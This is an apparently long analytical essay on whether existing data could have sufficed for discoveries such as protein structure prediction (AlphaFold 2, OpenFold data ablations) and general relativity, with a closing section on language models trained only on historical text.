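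A 2022 contest gives some support to this view. The organiser published a file of binary data, presented it as a message from aliens, and gave readers two weeks to decode it. According to *alien message contest solution*, they solved it completely in two days. A short program had produced the file from a queue of numbers. It repeatedly took a pair, x and y, from the front of the queue and added xy + 1, x − y and y − x to the back. If a number was larger than 2 in absolute value, the program halved it and put it back instead. The organiser counted the result in favour of intelligence, but thought the puzzle was too easy. The numbers were in a standard computer format, and the file contained everything the program had done, "rather than being a series of measurements from a much larger system".

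Three frames of an apple are a tiny sample from a much larger system. To predict pixels from the laws of physics, the reasoner also has to specify a planet with apples on it, a camera pointing at one, and how the sensor turns light into numbers. One commenter argued that this link between laws and pixels would take far more bits than the laws themselves. Solomonoff induction penalizes the length of both, so a more complicated law with a simpler link might score higher. Another commenter replied that the link might fit into a megabyte. That is 8 million bits, more than a third of the raw data. A program that draws a shaded sphere moving downwards at a constant acceleration would be far shorter.

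The shaded-sphere program has to describe every spot on the apple and every drop of water separately, because it doesn't explain them. A program that simulated the whole universe from 500 bits of law could in principle explain why apples have spots and why drops have their shapes. It would still need to specify where and when each frame was taken, but this takes only about 330 bits to the nearest cubic metre and frame interval, since the observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10⁸⁰ cubic metres and has existed for about 10¹⁹ frame intervals. It would also need a rule for reading the sensor and a record of the chance events that led to this particular apple, which could be much longer. Nobody knows which program would be shorter in total, so the frames may or may not be enough in principle to identify much of physics.

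Even if the three frames are sufficient in principle, most of the evidence in them would concern atoms and light. An apple's appearance depends on chemistry, whereas gravity mainly has to hold the planet together and keep its star burning, which Newton's law would also do. Evidence for relativity would again have to come mostly from its consistency with the other laws. The search would also require simulating universes until one grew apples, so the frames would be nowhere near sufficient in practice.

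titotal ends with a trick that tests how much confidence would be justified. The two pictures in the reply, one of an apple and one of grass, are computer graphics, and the software that produced them contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. A reasoner that became confident of general relativity from these pictures would have been wrong about the process that made them. Commenters objected that a real photograph contains traces of real physics that a rendering lacks. That may be so, but the reasoner would have to know what such traces look like before it could use them to tell the two apart.

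### Starting from the scientific literature

No real AI system is in the position of Yudkowsky's webcam watcher, as titotal also says. Current systems have learned general relativity from the scientific literature before anyone shows them an apple. A reader observed in 2008 that the decoders in *That Alien Message* have a similar advantage, because they begin with thousands of years of established science. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a 2023 essay that discusses the apple passage, argues more generally that a system can skip steps only by reusing knowledge from elsewhere.

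A system that knows the usual size of an apple and the frame rate of a webcam can convert pixels into metres and estimate the strength of gravity from the same three frames. On Mars the 10.9 mm difference would be 4.1 mm. If each position has an error of one pixel and the apple is close to the size the system assumes, the frames supply about 5.5 bits in favour of the Earth over Mars, or odds of 46 to 1. They still supply about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ bits of evidence about the law of gravitation.

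The apple is therefore a poor guide to what an AI could find in existing scientific data. It shows that even with millions of pixels, no amount of intelligence can make up for an instrument that is too coarse. But scientists designed many of the experiments in the literature to isolate one variable or to detect a very small effect, as Cavendish did. Those results could contain the answer to an unsolved problem, even though three frames of an apple could never have revealed general relativity.

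## What does protein structure prediction show?

Proteins do most of the chemical work in living cells. A cell builds each protein as a chain of amino acids, drawn from 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein can do. Biologists can read the sequence of a chain cheaply, but measuring its shape is slow. Transformer, a publication about AI, notes that isolating a few proteins for long enough to photograph them can take a doctoral student most of a decade.

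For decades, researchers have tried to calculate a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. *The Protein Folding Problem* (Dill, Ozkan and colleagues, 2008) divides the task into three puzzles: what code links sequence to shape, how the chain folds, and whether we can predict the shape from the sequence. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 came close to solving the prediction puzzle for natural proteins with many known relatives. Its designers relied on data that were already public, so the case often comes up in arguments about how much a strong reasoner could find in existing measurements.

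### Yudkowsky's prediction

In a chapter he drafted in 2006 for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) imagined an AI that solves protein folding, orders custom-made proteins, and has working nanotechnology about a week later. In his story *That Alien Message*, the decoders solve the senders' equivalent of protein folding in "a century or so" of their own time, which by the story's figures is about a twentieth of a second for the senders.

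In a September 2021 chat published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works, Yudkowsky said he had been "on record as early as 2008" as expecting a superintelligence to solve protein folding, and that AlphaFold 2 had now done it with far less than superintelligence. He gave two reasons for his confidence. The first was that people could already make useful suggestions in searches for good configurations. The second was that evolution could not have produced proteins by small changes unless the space of folds was very regular, and such regularity can usually be exploited. In *AGI Ruin*, from 2022, he recalled critics who asked how even a superintelligence could solve the problem without "planet-sized supercomputers", and said he had heard this objection less often since AlphaFold 2.

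Those critics doubted that the computation was feasible. A chain can take astronomically many shapes, and simplified versions of the folding problem are NP-hard. But AlphaFold 2 makes its predictions on a single graphics processor, so Yudkowsky was right that the computation is feasible for natural proteins. AlphaFold 2 used a great deal of data, so its success doesn't show whether a reasoner could have managed with little. The AI in Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter also does more than AlphaFold 2. It designs proteins to perform chosen functions, while AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape of a given sequence. Yudkowsky has since acknowledged this difference.

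*A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic*, a forum post, objects to his argument from evolution. Evolution had billions of years and no limit on computation, so its success doesn't show that folding is easy in general. Living things use only a tiny subset of the possible sequences, with a few thousand families of folds, and AlphaFold works within that subset. The post still agrees that success on natural proteins was unsurprising. The small number of fold families also supports the case for existing data, because a learner needs fewer examples when there are fewer kinds of fold to learn.

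### Evidence in the sequences of related proteins

Related proteins in different species usually have different sequences but nearly the same shape. Biologists line up the relatives in a multiple sequence alignment, a table with a row for each sequence and a column for each position in the chain. If a mutation makes one amino acid bulkier, the protein may work poorly until a neighbouring amino acid becomes smaller. Positions that touch in the folded protein therefore tend to change together, as *Inferring Pairwise Interactions from Biological Data Using Maximum-Entropy Probability Models* explains, so columns that vary together are clues to the protein's shape.

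The raw correlations can mislead. Suppose position A touches B and B touches C, and each pair has a correlation of 0.8. In the simplest case, A and C will have a correlation of 0.64 without touching, and will rank above a pair that really does touch but has a correlation of only 0.5. Researchers deal with this by direct coupling analysis, which *From Principal Component to Direct Coupling Analysis of Coevolution in Proteins* sets out. They fit one model to the whole sequence:

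P(a₁, …, a_L) = (1/Z) × exp[ Σᵢ hᵢ(aᵢ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ) ].

Here aᵢ is the amino acid at position i, hᵢ describes how strongly each amino acid is favored at that position, Jᵢⱼ describes the direct coupling between positions i and j, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Of all the models that reproduce how often each amino acid and each pair occurs in the alignment, this one has the highest entropy, so it assumes as little as possible beyond those frequencies. In the example, B fully explains the correlation between A and C, so their direct coupling is zero. The pairs of positions with the strongest couplings are the predicted contacts.

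The data are more limited than a simple count of bits suggests. A protein of 100 amino acids has 4,950 pairs of positions. If 150 pairs are in contact, it takes just under 1,000 bits to specify which ones, and an alignment of 1,000 sequences contains about 430,000 bits of raw text. But the model has about two million coupling values to estimate, and sequences from closely related species add little because they are nearly copies of each other.

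Marks, Colwell and colleagues (2011), in *Protein 3D Structure Computed from Evolutionary Sequence Variation*, showed that large protein families contain enough evidence to determine whole folds. They describe such a family as a record of "millions of evolutionary experiments". They computed shapes for 15 proteins of 50 to 260 amino acids without using the measured structure of any similar protein. The error was between 2.7 and 4.8 ångströms over at least two thirds of each chain. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of a small atom, so the folds were correct but the positions of individual atoms were not reliable.

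The method needs many varied relatives, which most protein families of unknown structure lacked. Some came from metagenomics, in which researchers sequence all the DNA in a sample of soil, seawater or gut contents instead of growing microbes one species at a time. In 2017 Sergey Ovchinnikov, David Baker and colleagues reported that these sequences more than tripled the number of families with enough relatives for accurate modelling. They produced models for 614 families of unknown structure, including 137 with folds not found in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures. People had mostly collected the sequences to study microbes and their habitats, so this is probably the clearest example in the history of structure prediction of data proving useful for a purpose other than the one they were collected for.

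### How AlphaFold 2 used the alignments

An alignment is also AlphaFold 2's main input. The network passes information back and forth between the alignment and a table of how each pair of positions is related. It then places each amino acid in space and repeats the process on the result to refine it. Training adjusts the network's parameters until the predicted shapes match measured ones. The network can therefore learn links between alignments and shapes that the formula for pairwise couplings leaves out.

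AlphaFold 2 learned from about 132,000 measured structures. DeepMind also had the network predict shapes for some 356,000 further alignments and used these predictions as extra training data. The designers improved the prior, in Bayesian terms, by building in knowledge such as the fact that rotating a molecule doesn't change its shape. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* says that narrowing the search in this way was a large part of the success.

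Every two years, the organisers of a contest called CASP ask for predictions of protein structures that experimenters have not yet published. Scores run from 0 to 100 and roughly reflect how much of the predicted chain lies close to its measured position. At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4. CASP researchers regard 90 as equivalent to experimental accuracy, and no earlier program had reached it. Even the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project's *What Was AlphaFold?*, a hostile essay from a branch of the American professors' association, calls the improvement shocking.

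### How few structures were enough?

DeepMind did not release the code for training AlphaFold 2, so Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues rebuilt it (*OpenFold*, 2024). Their copy performs almost identically. *OpenProteinSet* reports mean scores of 73.8 for OpenFold and 74.6 for AlphaFold 2 on 90 protein domains from the next CASP contest.

Ahdritz and colleagues then retrained the network from scratch on random samples of 1,000 to 17,000 protein chains. In other runs they removed whole categories of shape, keeping only a fraction of the known topologies (the overall arrangements of a protein's parts), almost only proteins made of helices, or almost only proteins made of flat sheets. The table shows some of the results, all on the same test proteins. The score, lDDT-Cα, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a prediction reproduces the distances between nearby parts of the chain.

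| Training set | Approximate number of chains | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All structures, first phase of training | 132,000 | 0.83 |
| Random sample | 10,000 | 0.81 |
| Random sample | 1,000 | 0.64 |
| 10% of topologies | 6,400 | 0.68 |
| 5% of topologies | 2,000 | 0.57 |
| Mostly helices | 15,400 | 0.69 |
| Mostly sheets | 21,100 | 0.71 |

When trained on less than 8% of the structures, the network scored only about two points lower on a 100-point scale. Variety mattered more than number, since the network learned more from 10,000 assorted chains than from 21,100 chains made mostly of sheets. But even networks trained on very few sheets or very few helices got the general shape of those regions roughly right. Ahdritz and colleagues conclude that the network learns mainly from local patterns, which recur across very different folds.

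They also point out that the 1,000-chain version scored higher than the first AlphaFold, which had a median of 0.62 at CASP13 in 2018. They infer that the new design needs a hundred times less data than the old one. This is some of the best support for Yudkowsky's view that improved reasoning can replace data, but a hundred is too high. The two scores come from different sets of proteins, and the newer network had newer alignments. The short runs also missed things that full training provides, including the rarer local structures, and a fully trained OpenFold scores about 0.90.

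### How early would the data have sufficed?

The Protein Data Bank passed 10,000 entries around 1999. Many entries repeat the same protein, so it probably took a few more years to reach 10,000 distinct chains. On a quick reading of the OpenFold results, that was enough data for something close to AlphaFold 2, more than fifteen years before DeepMind built it.

That reading doesn't account for the sequence data. The experiments cut the number of structures but kept modern alignments. Ahdritz and colleagues stress that the network learns how alignments relate to structures, and that much of the structural information is already in the alignments. Around 2000, public databases held fewer than a million protein sequences, while the largest collection that AlphaFold 2 searched held more than two billion. Many proteins that now have thousands of known relatives would have had a handful then.

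A random sample of today's archive is also more varied than the archive of 2000, which was biased towards small, soluble proteins that crystallize easily. The runs on a few topologies suggest that such a bias could reduce accuracy considerably.

The network's design contains information from later data, because DeepMind's researchers chose which ideas to keep by testing them on the large modern archive. Even a network trained on 1,000 chains benefits from those tests. A much stronger reasoner might have needed fewer of them, since some of the design choices, such as the treatment of rotation, follow from geometry alone. Nobody knows how many of the other choices it could have worked out without trying them.

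Computing power would have been a smaller obstacle. OpenFold reached about 90% of its final accuracy in 1,500 GPU-hours. Assuming 10¹⁴ operations per second per GPU, that is about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, which would have taken the fastest computer of 2000 roughly three years.

The most secure date for when the data became sufficient comes from Marks and colleagues, who predicted the folds of large protein families in 2011 without training on measured structures. For such families, the evidence was probably sufficient in principle about nine years before AlphaFold 2, if not earlier, and the field lacked the methods to use it. For families whose relatives were found only in metagenomic surveys, the alignments became available just a few years before AlphaFold 2. A direct test would be to retrain AlphaFold 2 on only the structures and sequences available by a given year.

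### Measured structures and the physics of folding

Sceptics, however, stress that AlphaFold depended on unusually good data. According to an article in Transformer, it learned from generations of biologists who took pictures of real proteins, rather than working out structures from first principles. Those biologists had also built an archive in a standard format, with a clear target to predict and established ways to check the answers. There is "no Cancer Data Bank", the article adds. The archive's coverage of proteins is exceptional even within molecular biology. When Ahdritz and colleagues wrote, it contained only 1,664 structures of RNA, the chemical relative of DNA that carries genetic messages.

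This is correct, and it is consistent with the claim that existing data can be enough, because the results of deliberate experiments are existing data too. But it means that AlphaFold 2 is not evidence that a reasoner could have skipped those experiments. Marks and colleagues came closer to showing that, because they inferred the contacts from sequences alone, but they still needed measured structures to check whether they were right.

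A reasoner that knew only the laws of physics and one protein's sequence could in principle simulate the chain until it folded. Dill and MacCallum, in *The Protein-Folding Problem, 50 Years On*, report that detailed simulations had done this for a few small proteins. AlphaFold 2 uses a different approach. *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* compared the steps by which prediction programs assemble a chain with laboratory data on how real chains fold. AlphaFold 2 classified the folding behaviour of proteins with an accuracy of 0.61, and the programs did worse overall than a trivial rule based on features such as chain length. Ahdritz and colleagues, however, refer to evidence that the fully trained network acquires an implicit measure of a structure's energy. These findings are compatible, because the network may have learned which final shapes are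 stable without learning how a chain reaches them. It has therefore gone much further on Dill's third puzzle than on the second.

### Proteins with few relatives

AlphaFold 2 is less accurate for proteins with few known relatives, as expected if it depends on alignments. DeepMind found that its accuracy drops sharply when the alignment contains fewer than about 30 sequences. *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein-ligand docking* (2024) found that AlphaFold 3 also depends heavily on varied alignments, although the rival programs Chai-1 and Boltz-1 depend on them less. For proteins without any alignment, the review *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design* recommends protein language models, which learn general patterns in amino-acid sequences from huge databases.

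More related sequences would help, but for many of these proteins the existing data are sufficient in principle. Many small proteins fold correctly by themselves in a test tube, so their sequence and the laws of physics must determine their shape. The obstacle is that calculating the shape from these takes too much computation.

### Proteins with more than one shape

A few proteins switch between quite different folds, and AlphaFold 2 has predicted both folds of some of them. But *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* found that all the proteins in its own test were in OpenFold's list of training structures, a close stand-in for AlphaFold 2's.

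To test whether the network can predict alternative shapes it hasn't memorized, Bryant and Noé retrained it on an archive with those shapes removed. According to *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, the retrained network, CFold, predicted 57% of them correctly. It did well when the difference between a protein's shapes was small or moderate, but poorly when it was large. In *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, Schafer and Porter (2025) tested CFold on eight fold-switching proteins and got one accurate, confident prediction of a fold that wasn't in its training data.

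This limitation comes partly from the data. The Protein Data Bank mostly records single shapes, and an entry rarely includes the other shapes a protein can take or how often it takes them. The newest models use simulations to fill this gap. In *BioEmu2*, Gastegger, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained a network on measured and predicted structures and many simulations of moving molecules. The network's predictions of single structures are comparable to those of the best openly available programs of 2026, including ESMFold2, OpenFold3, Protenix v2 and OpenDDE. Its overall error ranged from 2.0 to 6.6 ångströms on four very large complexes of 3,508 to 5,832 amino acids.

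BioEmu2 can also generate the range of shapes that a molecule takes at room temperature. For single proteins and pairs of proteins, it finds about half the states seen in full simulations. Its estimates of their energies are off by 0.7 to 1.2 kilocalories per mole, so it typically gets the relative frequency of a state wrong by a factor of three to eight. These comparisons are with simulations, which have errors of their own. An older version of the model still does better on single proteins, and Gastegger and colleagues think this is because they had tuned it on laboratory measurements of protein stability. Simulation has supplied much of what the archive lacks, but new kinds of measurement still seem to help.

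### Unfamiliar bound molecules

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, so chemists want to know exactly how a small molecule, or ligand, sits in the protein's pocket. Programs such as AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 predict the protein and the ligand together. Runs N' Poses, the best-known test of these predictions on unfamiliar cases, contains 2,600 protein–ligand structures from after the programs' training cutoff. Its makers graded each structure by how closely the ligand and its position in the pocket resemble something in the training data. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026) reports that they found the programs largely memorise ligand positions.

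Developers now treat the cases least similar to the training data as the real challenge. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) compares four programs on cases with 0–20% similarity. A prediction succeeds only if the ligand lies within 2 ångströms of its measured position and makes the right contacts with the protein. The test includes only 83 protein–ligand systems that all four programs could process, so modest differences between programs mean little.

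There is good evidence that the method is part of the problem. *Pyrite* (2026) examined sets of alternative positions that Boltz-2, Protenix and ESMFold2 generated for the same ligand. The programs' own confidence scores and a standard estimate of binding energy were both barely better than chance at picking out the best position. Choosing the best one each time would have given much better results, so the programs had already generated better answers than the ones they ranked first. A better reasoner could improve the choice without new structures, but it might not close the whole gap, because the archive has little data on some kinds of ligand.

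A user can get some warning of a wrong answer by running the program repeatedly, because the program is more likely to be right when its predictions agree with each other. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) found this pattern in more than 13,000 sets of 25 predictions for Runs N' Poses cases.

### Which version of the claim the case supports

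Structural biologists still measure protein structures experimentally. The AAUP-NC essay draws on a study by the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, who asked structural biologists whether they trust predictions enough to skip experimental validation. Only 6% said they do always or most of the time, while 42% usually do not and 29% never do. The survey measures trust, which can lag behind accuracy. But a drug designer who needs accurate atomic positions has reason to check predictions, particularly with an unfamiliar ligand. Predictions alone are therefore not yet sufficient for many purposes.

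AlphaFold 2 nevertheless establishes the first half of the weak version of the claim. Existing data contained the answer to a famous open problem for a large class of proteins, and a better method extracted it. The OpenFold experiments showed that the method needed far fewer structures than people had collected. Neither result supports the moderate or the strong version. People chose this example after it had succeeded, and few other fields have a comparable archive.

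The second half of the weak version is that a better reasoner would need fewer experiments to solve the remaining problems. The early signs are mixed. AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project reports from Hill and Stein's study that structural biologists now spend 40% of their time determining structures, down from 47%, and that research on proteins without a known structure has risen by between 23% and 32% relative to research on other proteins. About 12% of those who use a common X-ray method now start from an AlphaFold prediction. Structural biologists are also publishing more experimental structures than before. So far, predictions have made experiments easier and shifted them towards harder proteins, but have not reduced their number.

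A test by Gastegger and colleagues suggests how much a single measurement could help. BioEmu2 failed badly on a complex of 4,020 amino acids, with an error of 71.2 ångströms. When the researchers supplied one contact between two of the chains, the error fell to 5.0 ångströms. Specifying one pair of amino acids among the roughly eight million in the complex takes about 23 bits. The researchers already knew the structure and could choose a helpful contact, so an experimenter who didn't know it might need several attempts to find one as useful.

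## Could relativity have been found from the data available before Einstein?

Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity shows that a human can find a deep law of nature using measurements that already exist. The theory holds that matter and energy curve space and time, and that falling bodies follow the straightest possible paths through them. Einstein began work on it in 1907 with only a handful of observations to guide him, and he finished in November 1915 without an important new one. AlphaFold 2, by comparison, learned from more than a hundred thousand measured protein structures.

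### What each observation contributed

In Newton's physics, a body's inertial mass measures how hard it is to accelerate, and its gravitational mass measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. Nothing in the theory explains why the two should be equal. According to *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), Newton's pendulum experiments confirmed the equality to within one part in a thousand, Laplace to one in ten million, and Loránd Eötvös to one in a billion.

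A match this close supplies about 30 bits of evidence against any theory in which each material has its own ratio of the two masses. But Newton's theory avoids this penalty by taking the equality as an extra postulate, so the match didn't favour general relativity over Newton. It gave Einstein a clue. A body at height z obeys

mᵢ × d²z/dt² = −m_g × g.

An observer who falls with acceleration g measures heights as z′ = z + ½gt², and finds

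d²z′/dt² = g × (1 − m_g/mᵢ).

When the masses are equal, the right-hand side is zero for every body, and gravity disappears from the falling observer's surroundings. Einstein called this the happiest thought of his life. It became the equivalence principle, by which nobody in a small closed box can tell gravity from acceleration. If gravity depends this much on the observer's motion, it might be part of the geometry of space and time.

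In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light. They expected a shift of 0.4 of a fringe in an interference pattern and saw less than a twentieth of that. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts how Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether by proposing that objects shorten as they move through it, which cancels the expected shift. Einstein's special relativity of 1905 instead made the constant speed of light a postulate. Lorentz's completed theory predicts the same measurements, so more experiments of this kind could not have shown which theory was right, and physicists chose Einstein's, which was simpler. Newton's instantaneous gravity conflicts with special relativity, so Einstein had a reason to replace it even where it fitted every observation.

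Mercury provided the only number that Newton's theory got wrong. The pull of the other planets turns the long axis of its orbit by about 530 arcseconds per century, and astronomers had measured about 43 more. General relativity predicts an extra turn, in radians per orbit, of

6πGM / (c² × a × (1 − e²)),

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is half the orbit's long axis, and e measures how far the orbit departs from a circle. Astronomers already knew all of these. The formula gives 5.02 × 10⁻⁷ radians, and Mercury completes 415 orbits per century, so the total is 43 arcseconds with nothing left to adjust.

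How strongly Mercury's orbit favours general relativity depends on the theory it is compared with. If the measurement had a random error of 2 arcseconds, Newton's theory alone misses by more than 21 times the error, which is over 300 bits of evidence against it. But astronomers had proposed a hidden planet, Vulcan, to explain the discrepancy. If a theory with hidden matter could have produced any anomaly between −100 and +100 arcseconds, Mercury's orbit favours general relativity over that theory by only about five bits. Half a century of failed searches had made Vulcan unlikely by 1915, though dust near the Sun remained a possible explanation.

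### Rival theories and a costly mistake

Physicists had other ways to change Newton's theory. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall showed that Mercury's predicted orbit would match observations if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. The same change would turn the Moon's orbit by about 137 extra arcseconds per century, and by 1903 lunar astronomers knew this was wrong. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a theory of gravity that was consistent with both special relativity and the equality of inertial and gravitational mass. Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published their own draft theory that year.

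| Theory | Extra turn of Mercury's orbit (arcseconds per century) | Bending of starlight at the Sun's edge (arcseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Newton, without hidden matter | 0 | 0 or 0.87, depending on whether gravity pulls on light |
| Nordström, 1913 | −7 | 0 |
| Einstein and Grossmann's draft, 1913 | 18 | 0.87 |
| General relativity, 1915 | 43 | 1.75 |
| Measured | 43, known by 1882 | about 1.75, first measured in 1919 |

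Nordström's theory was also consistent with the equality of inertial and gravitational mass and the constancy of the speed of light, so those facts were not enough to single out general relativity. Mercury's orbit could distinguish the two theories, and that measurement was already more than thirty years old. The existing data were therefore probably sufficient in principle, provided that the reasoner gave little weight to unseen matter near the Sun. Most astronomers would still have wanted more evidence before using the theory. The eclipse expeditions of 1919 tested its prediction for the bending of starlight, which could not be adjusted by assuming an unseen planet.

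Einstein and Grossmann could have finished much sooner. As Zahavy describes, Grossmann had already found the right mathematical object, the Riemann curvature tensor, and derived from it an expression almost identical to the final one. He then wrongly concluded that it did not reduce to Newton's law in weak, unchanging fields. The error lay in what the two men assumed such a field looked like. They abandoned the expression, built clumsier equations, and Einstein spent two years defending them. In November 1915 he submitted four papers in four weeks, and the last contained the field equations:

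Rᵢₖ − ½gᵢₖR = −κTᵢₖ.

The left side describes the curvature of space and time, the right side describes matter and energy, and κ is a constant fixed by the strength of gravity. A reasoner that made fewer mathematical mistakes could have written this equation down in 1913. The delay is a good example of Yudkowsky's claim that human minds need far too much evidence to recover from a wrong turn.

### Did scarce data rule out induction?

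Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that neither induction, which finds general rules in many observations, nor deduction, which derives consequences from premises, could have produced general relativity. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have found almost no error to reduce, because Newton's law fitted nearly everything and an unseen planet, Vulcan, could account for the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Such a system would more likely have added a planet than replaced the geometry of space. Deduction would have failed because it has to start from axioms, and nobody yet had the ones Einstein used.

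That leaves abduction, the invention of an explanation for a surprising fact. Zahavy thinks Einstein did this by imagining what a person would feel while falling from a roof or standing in an accelerating elevator. He calls large language models "structurally incapable" of such abduction because they have no bodily experience. He accepts that a model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of the theory, and suggests that training in interactive simulated worlds might supply what models lack.

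The argument is persuasive about curve-fitting. Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on simulated planets that obeyed Newton's law exactly. It learned to predict orbits well but did not find the law behind them, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang Jiaxin 张佳欣, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of a *Nature* article. The researchers found that it used a different, incorrect law of gravity for each planetary system. The data were plentiful and contained the answer, but the learning method failed to extract it because good predictions did not require a single short law. Methods that look for simple structure do better. Zahavy himself cites AI Physicist, a program that recovered conservation laws from simulated motion.

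Scarce data are much less of an obstacle for a reasoner with strong priors over theories. The data available in 1907 contained an error signal, but whether a system could use it depends on how the system measures error. Mercury travels about 540 million arcseconds around the Sun in a century, so the 43-arcsecond error in the Newtonian prediction is less than a ten-millionth of the total. A system trained to reduce its average squared error would barely respond to it. A Bayesian reasoner compares the error with the precision of the measurement, and so gets the 300 bits of evidence against unmodified Newtonian gravity.

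Zahavy's point about patches is harder to answer. Hall's exponent takes perhaps ten more bits to write down than Newton's 2, while the mathematics of curved spacetime takes many more. Given only Mercury's orbit, Solomonoff induction might well have preferred Hall's law. The Moon's orbit would have ruled that law out, but a hidden cloud of dust would have been consistent with both orbits. However, dust doesn't resolve the conflict between Newtonian gravity and special relativity. To give one consistent account of light, motion and gravity, a theory with dust would need extra bits to describe both the dust and a repair for that conflict, whereas general relativity explains Mercury's orbit and resolves the conflict without either addition.

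In 1971, David Lovelock proved that a few assumptions leave little choice in the equations of gravity. Suppose gravity is the geometry of a four-dimensional spacetime, the equations contain no derivatives of the metric gᵢₖ beyond the second, and energy and momentum are conserved locally. Then the left side of the field equations must be a multiple of Einstein's expression, plus at most a constant times gᵢₖ. Only two numbers remain to be measured: the strength of gravity, which Newton's theory already contains, and the cosmological constant, which affects the expansion of the universe. Astronomers had no good measurement of the cosmological constant until they observed distant supernovae in the 1990s, and reasoning alone could not have revealed its value in 1915.

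Strong priors of this kind come from earlier data. Special relativity rested on decades of experiments with electricity, magnetism and light, and the requirement that general relativity agree with Newton's theory in weak fields rested on two centuries of astronomy. Einstein had few *anomalies*, but he had a great deal of data in compressed form, as does an AI that has read the scientific literature.

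The claim about bodily imagination also seems too strong. A change of coordinates in the two equations for a falling object shows that gravity vanishes for an observer who falls with it. A system with no body could make that change, although it would still have to see why the result matters. Progress in mathematics suggests that AI can take at least small steps of this sort. In May 2026, an AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. Zhang reports that Mullainathan considers this a genuine conceptual advance because the system introduced some new abstractions. He adds that, unlike Einstein, the system was still combining ideas from the existing literature.

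### Theories that waited for new measurements

Quantum theory, the other great change in physics at the time, depended much more on new data. In the 1890s Wilhelm Wien's formula described the radiation from hot bodies well at the wavelengths physicists could then measure. At 2 micrometres and 1,500 kelvin, Wien's formula differs by less than 1% from the one that replaced it. In 1900 Heinrich Rubens and Ferdinand Kurlbaum measured much longer wavelengths, up to 51 micrometres, where the two formulas differ by a factor of about five at 1,000 °C. Max Planck found the correct formula within days of hearing their results, and two months later he derived it by assuming that energy comes in discrete amounts.

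A much better reasoner might have suspected earlier that classical physics was wrong. It wrongly implied that a hot body should radiate unlimited energy at short wavelengths, and it couldn't explain why atoms emit light only at particular wavelengths. Johann Balmer had published a formula for hydrogen's wavelengths in 1885. But these clues didn't show what should replace classical physics. Physicists needed many more experiments, on the scattering of particles by atoms, on X-rays and on the magnetism of single atoms, before they reached a full theory of quantum mechanics in the mid-1920s. Perhaps an ideal reasoner could have skipped some of them, but unlike with general relativity, there is no historical example of anyone doing so.

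Some cases from later particle physics look more like Einstein's. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), which tests programs for revising physical theories, examines eight episodes in which physicists formed concepts of the Standard Model, the current theory of elementary particles. Its methods, which introduce a concept only when measurements require it, account for two of the eight. In four others, physicists argued from consistency. For example, they proposed the charm quark so that certain unwanted particle decays would cancel out. They also showed that without a Higgs boson or something similar below about a trillion electronvolts, the theory would give probabilities greater than one. Experiments confirmed these ideas years or decades later.

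General relativity is therefore unusual but not unique. Existing data are most useful when two well-tested theories contradict each other and there are few ways to reconcile them, though quantum gravity has remained open for decades despite such a conflict. Even in favourable cases, some numbers have to be measured. The requirement that the theory be consistent set an upper limit on the Higgs boson's mass, but physicists had to build a collider to measure it.

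### Training a model on the knowledge of 1911

In February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis proposed an "Einstein Test" for artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that the test would involve training an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity. This would also show directly whether the data of the time were sufficient in practice for a machine.

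A 1911 knowledge cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds, because the model could read about the equivalence principle, the idea that Zahavy considers the essential jump. Einstein published the principle in 1907, and in 1911 he used it to predict that the Sun bends starlight, though by only half the correct amount. The model would still have to connect gravity with curved geometry and find the equations, which took Einstein another four years.

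Several groups have trained models on historical text. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, built GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion parameters, in a project named Machina Mirabilis. He trained the standard version on about 22 billion tokens, or word fragments, mostly from before 1900. That version includes some later text, according to the model page for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, so Hla made another from a cleaner base. He continued training it on physics texts from before 1900, then used reinforcement learning aimed at discovery. He also trained *GPT-1905* on about 40 billion tokens, with a cutoff just before special relativity.

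Hla wanted GPT-1900 to arrive at quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. According to Zhang, Hla gave it descriptions of observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, along with Einstein's elevator thought experiment. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to light quanta, but it didn't develop the suggestion. Most of its answers were failures that imitated the language of old physics books. The model couldn't make use of the elevator thought experiment, and because Hla supplied it, the test didn't show whether a model could have invented it.

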